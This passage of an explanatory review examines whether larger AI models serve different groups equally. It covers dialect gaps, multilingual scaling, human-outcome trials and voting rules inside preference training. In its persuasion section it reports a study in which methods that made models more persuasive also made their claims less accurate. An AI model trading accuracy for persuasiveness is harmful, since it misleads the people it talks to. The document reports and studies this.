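Later studies found similar gaps in what models can do. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reported that larger models were not inherently better at handling African American English, and that even Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did much worse on questions written in it. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced its gap from 0.116 to 0.043. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested whether models could identify the dialect of a conversation. Accuracy rose with size and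 then levelled off, but the bias towards dialects with more training text remained in the largest models. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English only 33% of the time and mistook it for American English 31% of the time.

The gap in perplexity can still be large. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared matching texts in Standard American English and other varieties. Typical perplexity was 4.9 times as high for Singapore English as for the standard text, 4.0 times for Indian English and 1.5 times for Chicano English. Randomly inserting characters into the standard text at a rate of 5% raised its perplexity by a factor of 4.4. A model may still answer a question in Singapore English well, since it can correctly process text to which it assigns a low probability.

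### The curse of multilinguality

Diaz and Madaio begin their paper with the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model of limited size gets worse at each language as developers add more languages. They suggest that the values of different communities compete in a similar way.

Longpre and colleagues measured this effect for languages with an extended version of the 2022 scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,K^{0.11} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,K^{-0.04}$$

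Here $K$ is the number of training languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens in the language being tested. With one language, this is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Longpre and colleagues estimated the two exponents of $K$ from their experiments. With their estimates, quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the size term by $4^{0.11} \approx 1.16$ and the data term by $4^{-0.04} \approx 0.95$. The size term grows because the languages share the model's limited capacity, and the data term shrinks because training on each language also helps with the others.

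The curse is mild by this estimate. To cover four times as many languages without raising the loss, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is 32% less text per language than before. The penalty also shrinks as models grow. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity a model needs to represent languages well has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, although a curse still appeared in its experiments.

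The effects behind these averages vary by language. English was among the five most helpful languages to train alongside for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto interfered with all the others. The formula also assumes equal amounts of text in each language, but the amounts on the web are unequal. In Wang and colleagues' data, English made up 35%, while seven low-resource languages together made up 0.8%. When the researchers raised each of those seven to 1%, results improved considerably in those languages and worsened slightly in the others.

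The analogy between values and languages is weak. If it held, larger models would ease the competition between values, which is the opposite of what Diaz and Madaio fear. But a model can recognise that a request is in Hindi and answer accordingly, whereas a request for a condolence message often doesn't show whether the family would want it to mention God, so even a model with unlimited capacity would have to guess. Diaz and Madaio make the related point that remedies for the curse require a definite list of languages and a metric for each, and that developers have neither for the many communities whose values may differ.

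### Gaps that widened

Photographs of household objects provide the clearest case of a gap that grew as models improved. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 image-recognition models on two collections of photographs from around the world, DollarStreet and GeoDE. As models got better at ImageNet, their accuracy on DollarStreet rose almost twice as fast for European photographs as for African ones, and the gap more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates for the two regions.

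Better models are not always larger, so Richards and colleagues also looked at scale separately. Neither more data nor more parameters reduced the gap. On average it seemed to grow, but the error bars were too wide to establish a trend. Retraining only the last layer of one model on DollarStreet photographs did reduce the gap, from 17.1 to 5.5 points on DollarStreet and from 4.9 to 1.6 on GeoDE, which the model had not trained on.

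The evidence for languages is more mixed. *Ticket-Bench* (2025) tested models as agents in several languages. The spread in accuracy between languages fell in the largest GPT-OSS models and in one type of Qwen3 model, but rose with size in three other families. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compared the part of a picture that a model selects for an English description with the part it selects for the same description in another language. The overlap was scored from 0 to 1, and the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages grew from 0.114 in the smaller model to 0.143 in the larger. The low-resource group had only three languages, and two of them, Arabic and Chinese, improved, so the wider gap must come from a sharp decline in the third.

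One of Diaz and Madaio's examples comes from *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, in which Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 vision-language models on photographs of 597 people, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. For each photograph, the models chose the best of eight labels, which included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The researchers compared models of the same design trained on either LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, or LAION-2B, which has 2 billion.

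Diaz and Madaio report that the larger dataset made models more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal. This is true of the largest design, ViT-L-14, but the rate for Black men fell in the two smaller designs below. The table shows how often the models chose "criminal" for Black and white men, with the smaller dataset first.

| Design | Black men | White men | Difference in points | Ratio |
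|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89% → 49% | 63% → 27% | 26 → 23 | 1.4 → 1.8 |
| ViT-B-32 | 99% → 80% | 89% → 33% | 10 → 46 | 1.1 → 2.4 |
| ViT-L-14 | 12% → 77% | 8% → 61% | 4 → 16 | 1.5 → 1.3 |

With ViT-B-32, results improved for both groups, but far more for white men, so the gap became much wider. With ViT-L-14, both groups did much worse, and the gap grew in percentage points but shrank as a ratio. With ViT-B-16, the gap shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio. With all three models, Black men received the label more often than white men at every dataset size.

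The experiment doesn't show that size alone caused the changes. The makers of the larger dataset also relaxed the filter that removes images whose text doesn't match, lowering the minimum similarity score from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues add that the batch size, the number of passes through the data and other settings probably affected the results, and that different labels could have reversed them. However, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a separate study in which moving from the smaller dataset to the larger one doubled a measure of gender bias and significantly increased racial bias.

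### Unequal performance and different values

Almost all of these results apply one standard to every group. Bengali and German speakers both want the right caption, and nobody wants a program to call them a criminal because of their face. The studies therefore show whether scale improves performance equally across groups. Better data may be enough to close a performance gap, and nobody would have to give up what they value.

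*CultureForest* (2026) comes closer to measuring differences in values because it tests whether models can reason about the social norms of particular countries and regions, so the right answer depends on the place. Larger models did better on average, but the gap between the regions where they scored best and worst did not shrink, and it widened in one of the test's settings. Letting the models reason for longer helped only a little and increased the gap in two settings. This gap is a noisy measure because a single unusual region can determine it. The test measures knowledge of a region's norms, not whether people there like a model's answers.

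*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) examined how well scaling laws describe models' ability to simulate people from different regions. The laws fitted better for regions whose largest cities appeared more often in a sample of training text, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Forecasts may therefore be less reliable for regions that people seldom write about, and a smooth curve for a frequently mentioned region is weak evidence about them.

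To test Diaz and Madaio's thesis directly, researchers would have to train a series of models that differ only in scale and ask members of several groups to judge the models' answers by their own standards. The thesis would gain strong support if one group's ratings fell as the models grew while the overall metric improved. HUMAINE and PRISM asked different groups for their own judgements, but the finished models they compared came from many companies and differed in much more than scale.

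## Whether people achieve more with larger models

Whichever group users belong to, their ratings of an answer don't show whether it helped them. In Lee and colleagues' study, for example, crossword players gave high ratings to a model that seldom improved their results. Conversely, a pupil who wants the answer to a sum may dislike a tutor who replies with a question, and still do better in the exam. Researchers therefore have to measure what happens after someone reads the answer, such as how long the job took or how an expert graded the finished work.

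A few studies have put a result of this kind on the vertical axis of a scaling law. They mostly fit a formula like

$$\text{result} = a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

where $C$ is the model's training compute or its number of parameters, and $b$ is the change that comes with each tenfold increase. Even a constant $b$ means diminishing returns, because each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

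### Translators and office professionals

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided, then five more with one of 13 language models or, in the control group, with no AI. Three experienced translators graded every translation out of seven, and participants earned a bonus for high grades.

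Translators without AI took ten minutes per text, and those with a model took just under seven. Among those with a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute was associated with 12.3% less time, a grade 0.25 points higher and 16.1% higher earnings per minute. The 12.3% comes from a formula that subtracts a fixed number of seconds for each tenfold increase. When Merali fitted a constant percentage instead, the time fell by about 9% per tenfold increase. At that rate, halving the time would take more than seven tenfold increases, and the models in the study spanned only a little over two.

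Slower translators gained more. Merali split the group by how long each person took to translate a text unaided. For every tenfold increase in compute, the slower half saved about 90 seconds per text and the faster half about 21, though the faster half's saving could be due to chance. Merali reports these as reductions of 21.1% and 4.9%, but seems to have calculated both from the whole group's average time. The fitted coefficients imply that with a typical model the slower half took about ten minutes and the faster half about four. Relative to each half's own time, the reductions are nearer 15% and 9%.

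In a larger trial under the same main title, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, such as evaluating suppliers' contracts or analysing an experiment, took 26 minutes on average. Access to one of the 13 models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of seven and increased base earnings per minute by 81%.

The evidence that better models saved more time is weaker. Task time fell by about 8% for each year newer the model was. But the analysis treats people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so part of the 8% may be the benefit of having any AI. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 6% fall in task time, but a difference at least that large would appear about 31% of the time even if compute had no effect. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but the estimates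 are too imprecise to support that split.

Graders also marked answers that the models wrote alone, on tasks that needed only analysis and writing. Those grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People working with the models averaged about 4.35, regardless of which model they used. They improved on the weaker models' answers, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and made the strongest models' answers worse.

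Merali suggests that people settle for work that is good enough and pull better drafts back towards their own level. The pay may have encouraged this, since a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a 7. But pay can't be the whole explanation, because most people averaged below 5, even though the best models' unedited answers would usually have earned the bonus. Some participants may not have recognised that the model's answer was better than theirs, or may have given the model only part of the task. A scaling curve for the models alone would have shown large gains in quality that did not appear in the finished work. The translators' grades did rise with compute, so this doesn't happen in every job.

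Newer models probably save more time than Merali's study found on tasks that involve operating other software, such as making slides or extracting data from long documents, because many can now operate the software themselves. In the study, time on these tasks fell by only 4.8% per year of model progress, which could be chance. Participants had a plain text chatbot with few tools, and Merali warns that this may understate what AI can do.

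### Persuasion

Studies of persuasion measure how far a model changes people's opinions. That is a measure of success for whoever wants those opinions changed, but the people persuaded may be no better off.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, surveyed 25,982 US adults about ten policy issues. Before answering, some read a message of 150 to 250 words written by one of 24 models or by a human researcher, while a control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size, 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The main formula adds 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size, or about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase ($1.26 \times \ln 10$).

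The curve that fitted best flattened faster than this. It implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model with 300 billion, and one with 30 trillion would gain about 1.25 points. The larger models' advantage may have come mostly from writing coherently and sticking to the assigned side of the argument, and the leading models already had perfect scores for doing so. After the researchers adjusted for these scores, size no longer predicted persuasion reliably.

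The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) shows larger returns to model size for veterans' healthcare than for affirmative action. It also warns that models trained specifically to persuade might exceed its estimated ceiling of about 12 points.

The team tested such training in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), where 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message by the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute raised persuasion by 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the increase was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85).

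Post-training affected persuasiveness more than scale did. Two versions of GPT-4o, about equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to get that gain from scale. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat the older GPT-4o after extra training to pick persuasive replies. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A developer who measured progress by persuasion would therefore record an improvement while readers received worse information.

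In the single-message study, no model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers. Two years later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than human experts. Models have evidently become better persuaders, but comparing them with people can't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

### Members of the public with medical questions

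Some of the largest gaps between a model's score and people's results come from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Seven doctors wrote the scenarios and supplied the right answers. Three groups used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

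The share of cases with at least one relevant condition fell at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

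The transcripts suggest why. In 16 of the 30 that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were relevant. People were hardly better than chance at choosing among them. Small differences in wording could also affect the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

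Benchmark scores did not predict how well people did with the models. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Tests in which a language model played the patient didn't predict people's results much better. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

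The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one that asked better questions could fix part of the problem. But Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will bring better results for users or only widen the gap between scores and results. The trial shows that a model with a high score can still fail to produce good results for users, but three models are too few to fit a scaling law and determine whether this problem shrinks with scale.

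### Experienced programmers

Experts can also get less from a model than its scores suggest. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin toss determined whether AI was allowed. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

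The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Earlier experiments had found large savings, but often on small, self-contained exercises. One reported a 56% speed-up in writing a very basic web server, a task that probably appears many times in models' training data.

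The setting was unfavourable to AI in other ways. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew the projects well. Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows programmers in general. They note that studies of other workers tend to find larger gains for the less experienced, as Merali did with translators.

The follow-up, which began in August 2025, used newer tools and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect, but they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have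 had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have deterred others. The researchers think AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, though they can't say by how much.

Asking people how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. People can sincerely give both answers, because AI makes it quick to build things that weren't worth building before, such as an interactive data display the project hardly needs. But the programmers in the first trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points, and METR's staff, who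 knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey.

The newest evidence comes from a pilot that compared two models on a single task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what programmers can do with current models. The pilot can't separate the effect of model size from that of post-training, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure.

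### An average gain in Sierra Leone

Some people can gain very little even when the average benefit is real. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For about eight weeks, pupils in half the classes spent half their lessons working in pairs with Gemini, in a mode meant to guide them towards an answer. Teachers planned and led these lessons. The other classes continued as usual, and an outside company set the tests.

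Scores in the Gemini classes rose by an extra 0.258 standard deviations (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. For each standard deviation by which a pupil's starting score was higher, the benefit grew by 0.195. If $z$ is the starting score in standard deviations above the average, then

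$$\text{benefit} \approx 0.258 + 0.195z$$

A pupil one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below it would gain about 0.06. The estimated gain falls to zero at 1.3 standard deviations below the average. The estimates are too rough to show that pupils below this point were made worse off, but they gained much less than the average pupil.

This is the opposite of the translators' result. A translator can use a model's draft, so a better draft saves the most time for someone who is slow without it. A pupil has to read the model's questions, work out a reply and remember the method afterwards, which may all be easier for those who are already ahead. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers hold weaker pupils back, and they don't expect more capable models to solve this without changes to the lessons.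 Their trial can't test that, because Google switched every class using Gemini from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. Whether such a gain counts as an improvement for the whole class is partly a question of values.

### The cost and shelf life of trials

Developers can object that trials with people are too slow and expensive to guide decisions about models. The medical trial finished collecting data in October 2024, but its results appeared in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones it tested. A participant in METR's first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. METR calls randomised trials very expensive and thinks the cost may rise, because as AI can do more work, the comparison group needs longer to do the same work by hand.

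The cost of these trials varies a great deal, however. The translators could earn at most $22 each, or $6,600 for all 300, and the medical participants received about £2,900 between them. METR's programmers worked for roughly 490 hours at $150 an hour, or about $74,000 in total. These sums leave out graders and researchers' time, but they are a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The cheaper trials rely on short or imaginary tasks, so a developer who wants evidence from real work has to pay more.

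Findings also go out of date, as benchmarks do, but some are affected more than others. The 19% slowdown was measured with particular tools at a particular time, so it may not apply to newer ones. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed is about people, so a new model doesn't make it obsolete, although researchers should check it again.

Studies that compare AI with no AI are difficult partly because fewer and fewer people will agree to work without it. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone a model and randomising which one they get. Testing a claim about larger models also requires this comparison between models. Merali did this with 13 models at once and METR with two. A developer could repeat such a test on the same tasks with each release, as long as the tasks still leave room for improvement.

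## What can be called an improvement when groups disagree

If one group did better with a new model and another did worse, even a perfect trial would not settle whether the model was an improvement overall. In the invented example of a larger model that is more accurate but more brusque, quality rises from 0.71 to 0.825 for group A and falls from 0.76 to 0.70 for group B. Someone has to choose a rule for combining the two groups' results before calling the larger model better or worse overall.

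### Four rules for two groups

Let $s$ be group B's share of the users. Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | Small model | Larger model | Improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the groups, equally weighted | 0.735 | 0.7625 | Yes |
| Score of the worst-off group | 0.71 | 0.70 | No |
| Better for someone and worse for no one | – | B loses 0.06 | No |
| Average weighted by population | $0.71 + 0.05s$ | $0.825 - 0.125s$ | Only if B is under about 66% of users |

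None of these rules is neutral. The equal average gives each group the same weight, so if A has a million members and B has a thousand, each member of B has a thousand times the influence of a member of A. The population-weighted average gives each person the same weight, which seems fairer, but small minorities then have little effect on the result. If B made up 1% of users, quality for B could fall from 0.76 to zero and the average would still rise.

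The worst-off rule comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements largely by how they treat the worst-off people. Diaz and Madaio suggest applying it to AI by measuring each group's result against that group's own values and using the worst one. The rule protects minorities but ignores everyone else's gains. Here a fall of 0.01 in the worst result outweighs group A's gain of 0.115.

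Under the Pareto standard, a change is an improvement only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. This standard favours whichever model came first, though it seems the safest rule because no group loses so that another can gain. If the larger model were already in use, replacing it with the small one would also fail the test, because group A would lose 0.115.

The two averages and the worst-off rule also work only if a score means the same thing in both groups. If a researcher had recorded group B's quality on a scale with numbers twice as large, it would have fallen from 1.52 to 1.40, and the equal average would have fallen slightly, from 1.115 to 1.1125. If the researcher had instead added 0.10 to all of B's scores, the worst-off score would have risen from 0.71 to 0.80. Each change reverses the result of the rule in question, although nobody's experience is different. The Pareto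 standard gives the same answer on every scale because it depends only on whether each group's score went up or down.

### Arrow's theorem

If nobody can justify a common scale, a natural fallback is to ask each group only for a ranking. Suppose three groups rank a small, a medium and a large model:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | Medium | Large |
| 2 | Medium | Large | Small |
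| 3 | Large | Small | Medium |

Two of the three groups prefer small to medium, two prefer medium to large, and two prefer large to small. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle, so no size beats both of the others, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions he thought a procedure for combining rankings should meet:

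- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With at least three options and at least two people, no procedure meets all five of Arrow's conditions. Arrow called them "value judgments", and anyone who uses a real voting method gives up at least one.

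With only two options, majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't affect a choice between one small model and one large one. It matters for leaderboards and scaling curves, which compare many models, though some assumptions avoid the problem even there.

Majority voting among an odd number of groups always gives a ranking if every group has a favourite model size and likes models less the further they are from that size. The top-ranked model is the favourite of the middle group when the groups are ordered by favourite size. Group 3 breaks this pattern because it prefers both the smallest and largest models to the medium one.

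People can also give grades, such as "good" or "poor", and the developer can rank models by their median grade. This meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, as long as everyone means roughly the same thing by each grade. If people's standards may differ greatly, grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a similar impossibility result applies.

Finally, researchers can measure how much better one model is for each person. The economist Amartya Sen showed that this is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem unless they can also compare the amounts between people. With such comparisons, they can use either averages or the worst-off rule. The two-group example avoids the theorem only because it assumes that a score of 0.70 is worse for group B than 0.71 is for group A. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. A common scale is easier to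 defend for some trial results, such as minutes saved or correct diagnoses, than for how pleased people are with an answer, although even a minute matters more to some people than to others.

### Conflicting metrics

Circular rankings occur in benchmark data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated metrics as voters and models as candidates, using published results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A search found similar circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Although the voters here are metrics rather than people, a user who cares only about speed would rank the models in the same order as the speed metric.

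Averaging each model's ranks avoids circular rankings but violates Arrow's last condition. When this method ranked 15 models on world history, Claude 3 Opus placed ahead of GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, reversed the order of those two. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects.

Searching for circles makes them look more common than they are. Across all the combinations of models and metrics that Gordienko and colleagues tested, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The 94% overstates the consistency, because four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy. With one accuracy metric and two measures of efficiency, the figure was 81%. How often circles occur therefore depends heavily on what the voters care about, and groups that mostly want the same thing should seldom produce them.

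They advise checking whether majority voting gives a consistent order before publishing a ranking. If it doesn't, a developer can see whether one model still beats every other, and if none does, publish the smallest set of models that each beat every model outside the set. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight procedures for combining results, on the grounds that a simple average treats all task metrics as alike, but someone still has to choose which procedure to use.

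### The voting rule inside preference training

Developers who train models on people's preferences also use a voting rule, often without having chosen it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda score if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

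Suppose 60% of people prefer a condolence message that mentions God to a secular one. With only these two messages, the religious one scores 0.6 and the secular one 0.4. Now add a clumsier version of the secular message, which everyone likes less than the original but which 40% still prefer to the religious one. The scores of the first two become

$$\text{religious: } \frac{0.6 + 0.6}{2} = 0.6 \qquad \text{secular: } \frac{0.4 + 1.0}{2} = 0.7$$

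Training now rewards the secular message most, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% still prefer the religious one. Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair of answers to the majority's choice. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes, and the religious message comes first again. A step that looks like routine data cleaning therefore determines which group's preferred message ranks first.

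Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. This may suit a mixed public, though critics think it rewards bland answers. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the result, which matters because language models write many versions of the same answer.

Real reward models have less freedom in how they score answers, because the same parameters determine every score. A simple reward model can therefore rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions a fix in which researchers adapted a voting rule to this setting.

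The data a developer collects can also rule out some ways of combining different groups' values. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies the two halves' values, which favours equality, ranks the first answer higher ($2 \times 2 = 4$ against $3 \times 1 = 3$). A developer who asks each person for a single comparison can't apply that rule, because a 50–50 vote could come from people who hardly care or from two camps that care a great deal. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can distinguish these cases.

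Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried to measure strength of preference. They proved that no training method that uses only wins and losses can always find the preferred model. If one model avoids a dangerous medical error and another wins two comparisons on style, the second has more wins even if avoiding the error matters more. In one ordinary training run, the average loss on preference data fell while 27 of the 100 examples they tracked got worse. The training was making trade-offs without information about which mattered.

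Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators state how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for over 25,000 pairs. Money provides a common scale, but people differ in how freely they name large sums, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's figures by their standard deviation. This removes differences due to wealth, but also real differences in how much people care. They were also trying to serve one set of preferences, the developer's, so their method doesn't settle how to weigh one group against another.

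Other training methods make the rule more visible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several, including personalisation and MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help the worst-off group. It warns that some are not yet settled practice. Another method, Nash learning, can mix answers when majority preferences form a cycle. In the example of three groups and three models, it would use each model a third of the time, so no group would always lose.

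### Proposals and what they cost

Diaz and Madaio propose separate scaling curves for different communities, with those communities choosing the vertical axis and collecting or labelling the test data. A researcher could take a series of models that differ only in size, as a test of their thesis requires, and have members of each group compare every model with a fixed reference model on the same requests. For each group $g$, the researcher would then fit

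$$\ln\frac{P_g}{1-P_g} = a_g + b_g \log_{10} N$$

where $P_g$ is the chance that a member prefers the model with $N$ parameters to the reference. A positive $b_g$ would mean that members liked the models more as size increased, and a negative one that they liked them less. The curves for two kinds of tweets in *Scaling Language Models* were an early step in this direction, but they applied the same metric, perplexity, to both groups.

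Measuring one win rate to within three percentage points takes about 1,070 independent comparisons. With 22 groups, as in HUMAINE, and five model sizes, the total is about 117,000. At the £9 an hour that Petrova and colleagues paid, and assuming ten minutes per comparison, paying participants would cost about £176,000. Fitting a single curve through all five sizes would need fewer comparisons. HUMAINE collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group, spread over 28 models, so each model had only 130 to 190 in a typical group. Taken alone, a win rate from that many comparisons is uncertain by seven to nine percentage points either way.

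Choosing which groups to include may be harder than paying to include them. Diaz and Madaio point out that communities form and dissolve, that people belong to several at once, and that some vulnerable communities don't want anyone to collect data about them.

Census weighting takes less work because it reuses votes a researcher already has. If a group makes up 20% of the population but 5% of the sample, each of its votes counts four times. Petrova and colleagues weighted their overall ranking this way. The weights correct an unbalanced sample, but they also magnify the noise in small groups, and the result is still a population-weighted average, in which the majority's preferences can outweigh those of minorities. The researcher also has to choose a population. The US and UK censuses describe the residents of two countries, but a chatbot's users may live anywhere.

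Letting communities choose their own metrics deals more directly with differences in values. But if one community measures correct answers and another measures respectful tone, nobody can average the results or say which community is worse off, so only the Pareto standard still works. Diaz and Madaio add that a community's values can themselves be toxic, so an evaluation can't rely only on measuring each group by its own standards.

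A developer can also avoid the choice by offering several models. If group A moves to the larger model and group B keeps the small one, quality is 0.825 for A and 0.76 for B. The change is then an improvement under all four rules, as long as A has any members. But the developer has to keep both models running, and people have to end up with the right one. Moondra and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between having few models, suiting people well and suiting many people. Their figures for Arena exaggerate how well a handful of rankings can suit many people.

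A single model with adjustable behaviour could achieve the same, if a setting could restore the old tone without making the answers less accurate. Users would have to find the setting and know what they want. In the follow-up to PRISM, participants chose the version that was given a written description of them less often than any other. Personal choice also doesn't settle matters that affect other people, such as whether a model should write misleading political messages for a user who wants them.

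### Small local systems and large general ones

Diaz and Madaio go further and question whether one model should serve everyone. Most methods for working through conflicts of values, such as town halls, focus groups and design workshops, were developed for small gatherings. It's unclear how they would work for a product with hundreds of millions of users. A smaller system designed for one community involves fewer conflicts, and the community's members can have more say in it.

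Defenders of large models can reply that a small group may still get better answers from a general model than from any model built only for that group. For this argument, the relevant comparison is between the models a group could use, not between groups. Suppose a general model answers 90% of English speakers' questions correctly and 70% of Marathi speakers', while the best model built only for Marathi answers 55%. Marathi speakers get more correct answers from the general model, even though it serves English speakers better.

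There is good evidence that small groups benefit from large-scale training. For example, adding data from the whole web improved Bengali captions. But the benefit of size can be hard to see in test scores. In *DialectLLM*, some of the smaller models' success at identifying dialects was illusory, because a short conversation often fits several dialects and a model that always guesses a common one labels many conversations correctly.

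Larger models do not remove every disadvantage. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* reports that the performance gap between African American English and standard English remained even when models rewrote the dialect questions into standard English before answering. The extra step also added cost, so speakers of the dialect could pay more for a worse service.

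The reply is therefore strongest for knowledge and skill, where a small group has too little data of its own. It is weaker for values, because more data doesn't settle whose values to follow or give a community control over the default. Adapting a large model with local data may combine the advantages of general and local systems, just as retraining one layer of an image model narrowed its regional gap. A fair test would have members of a community use the general model, an adapted version and a purpose-built local system for their own requests, and judge all three by their own standards.

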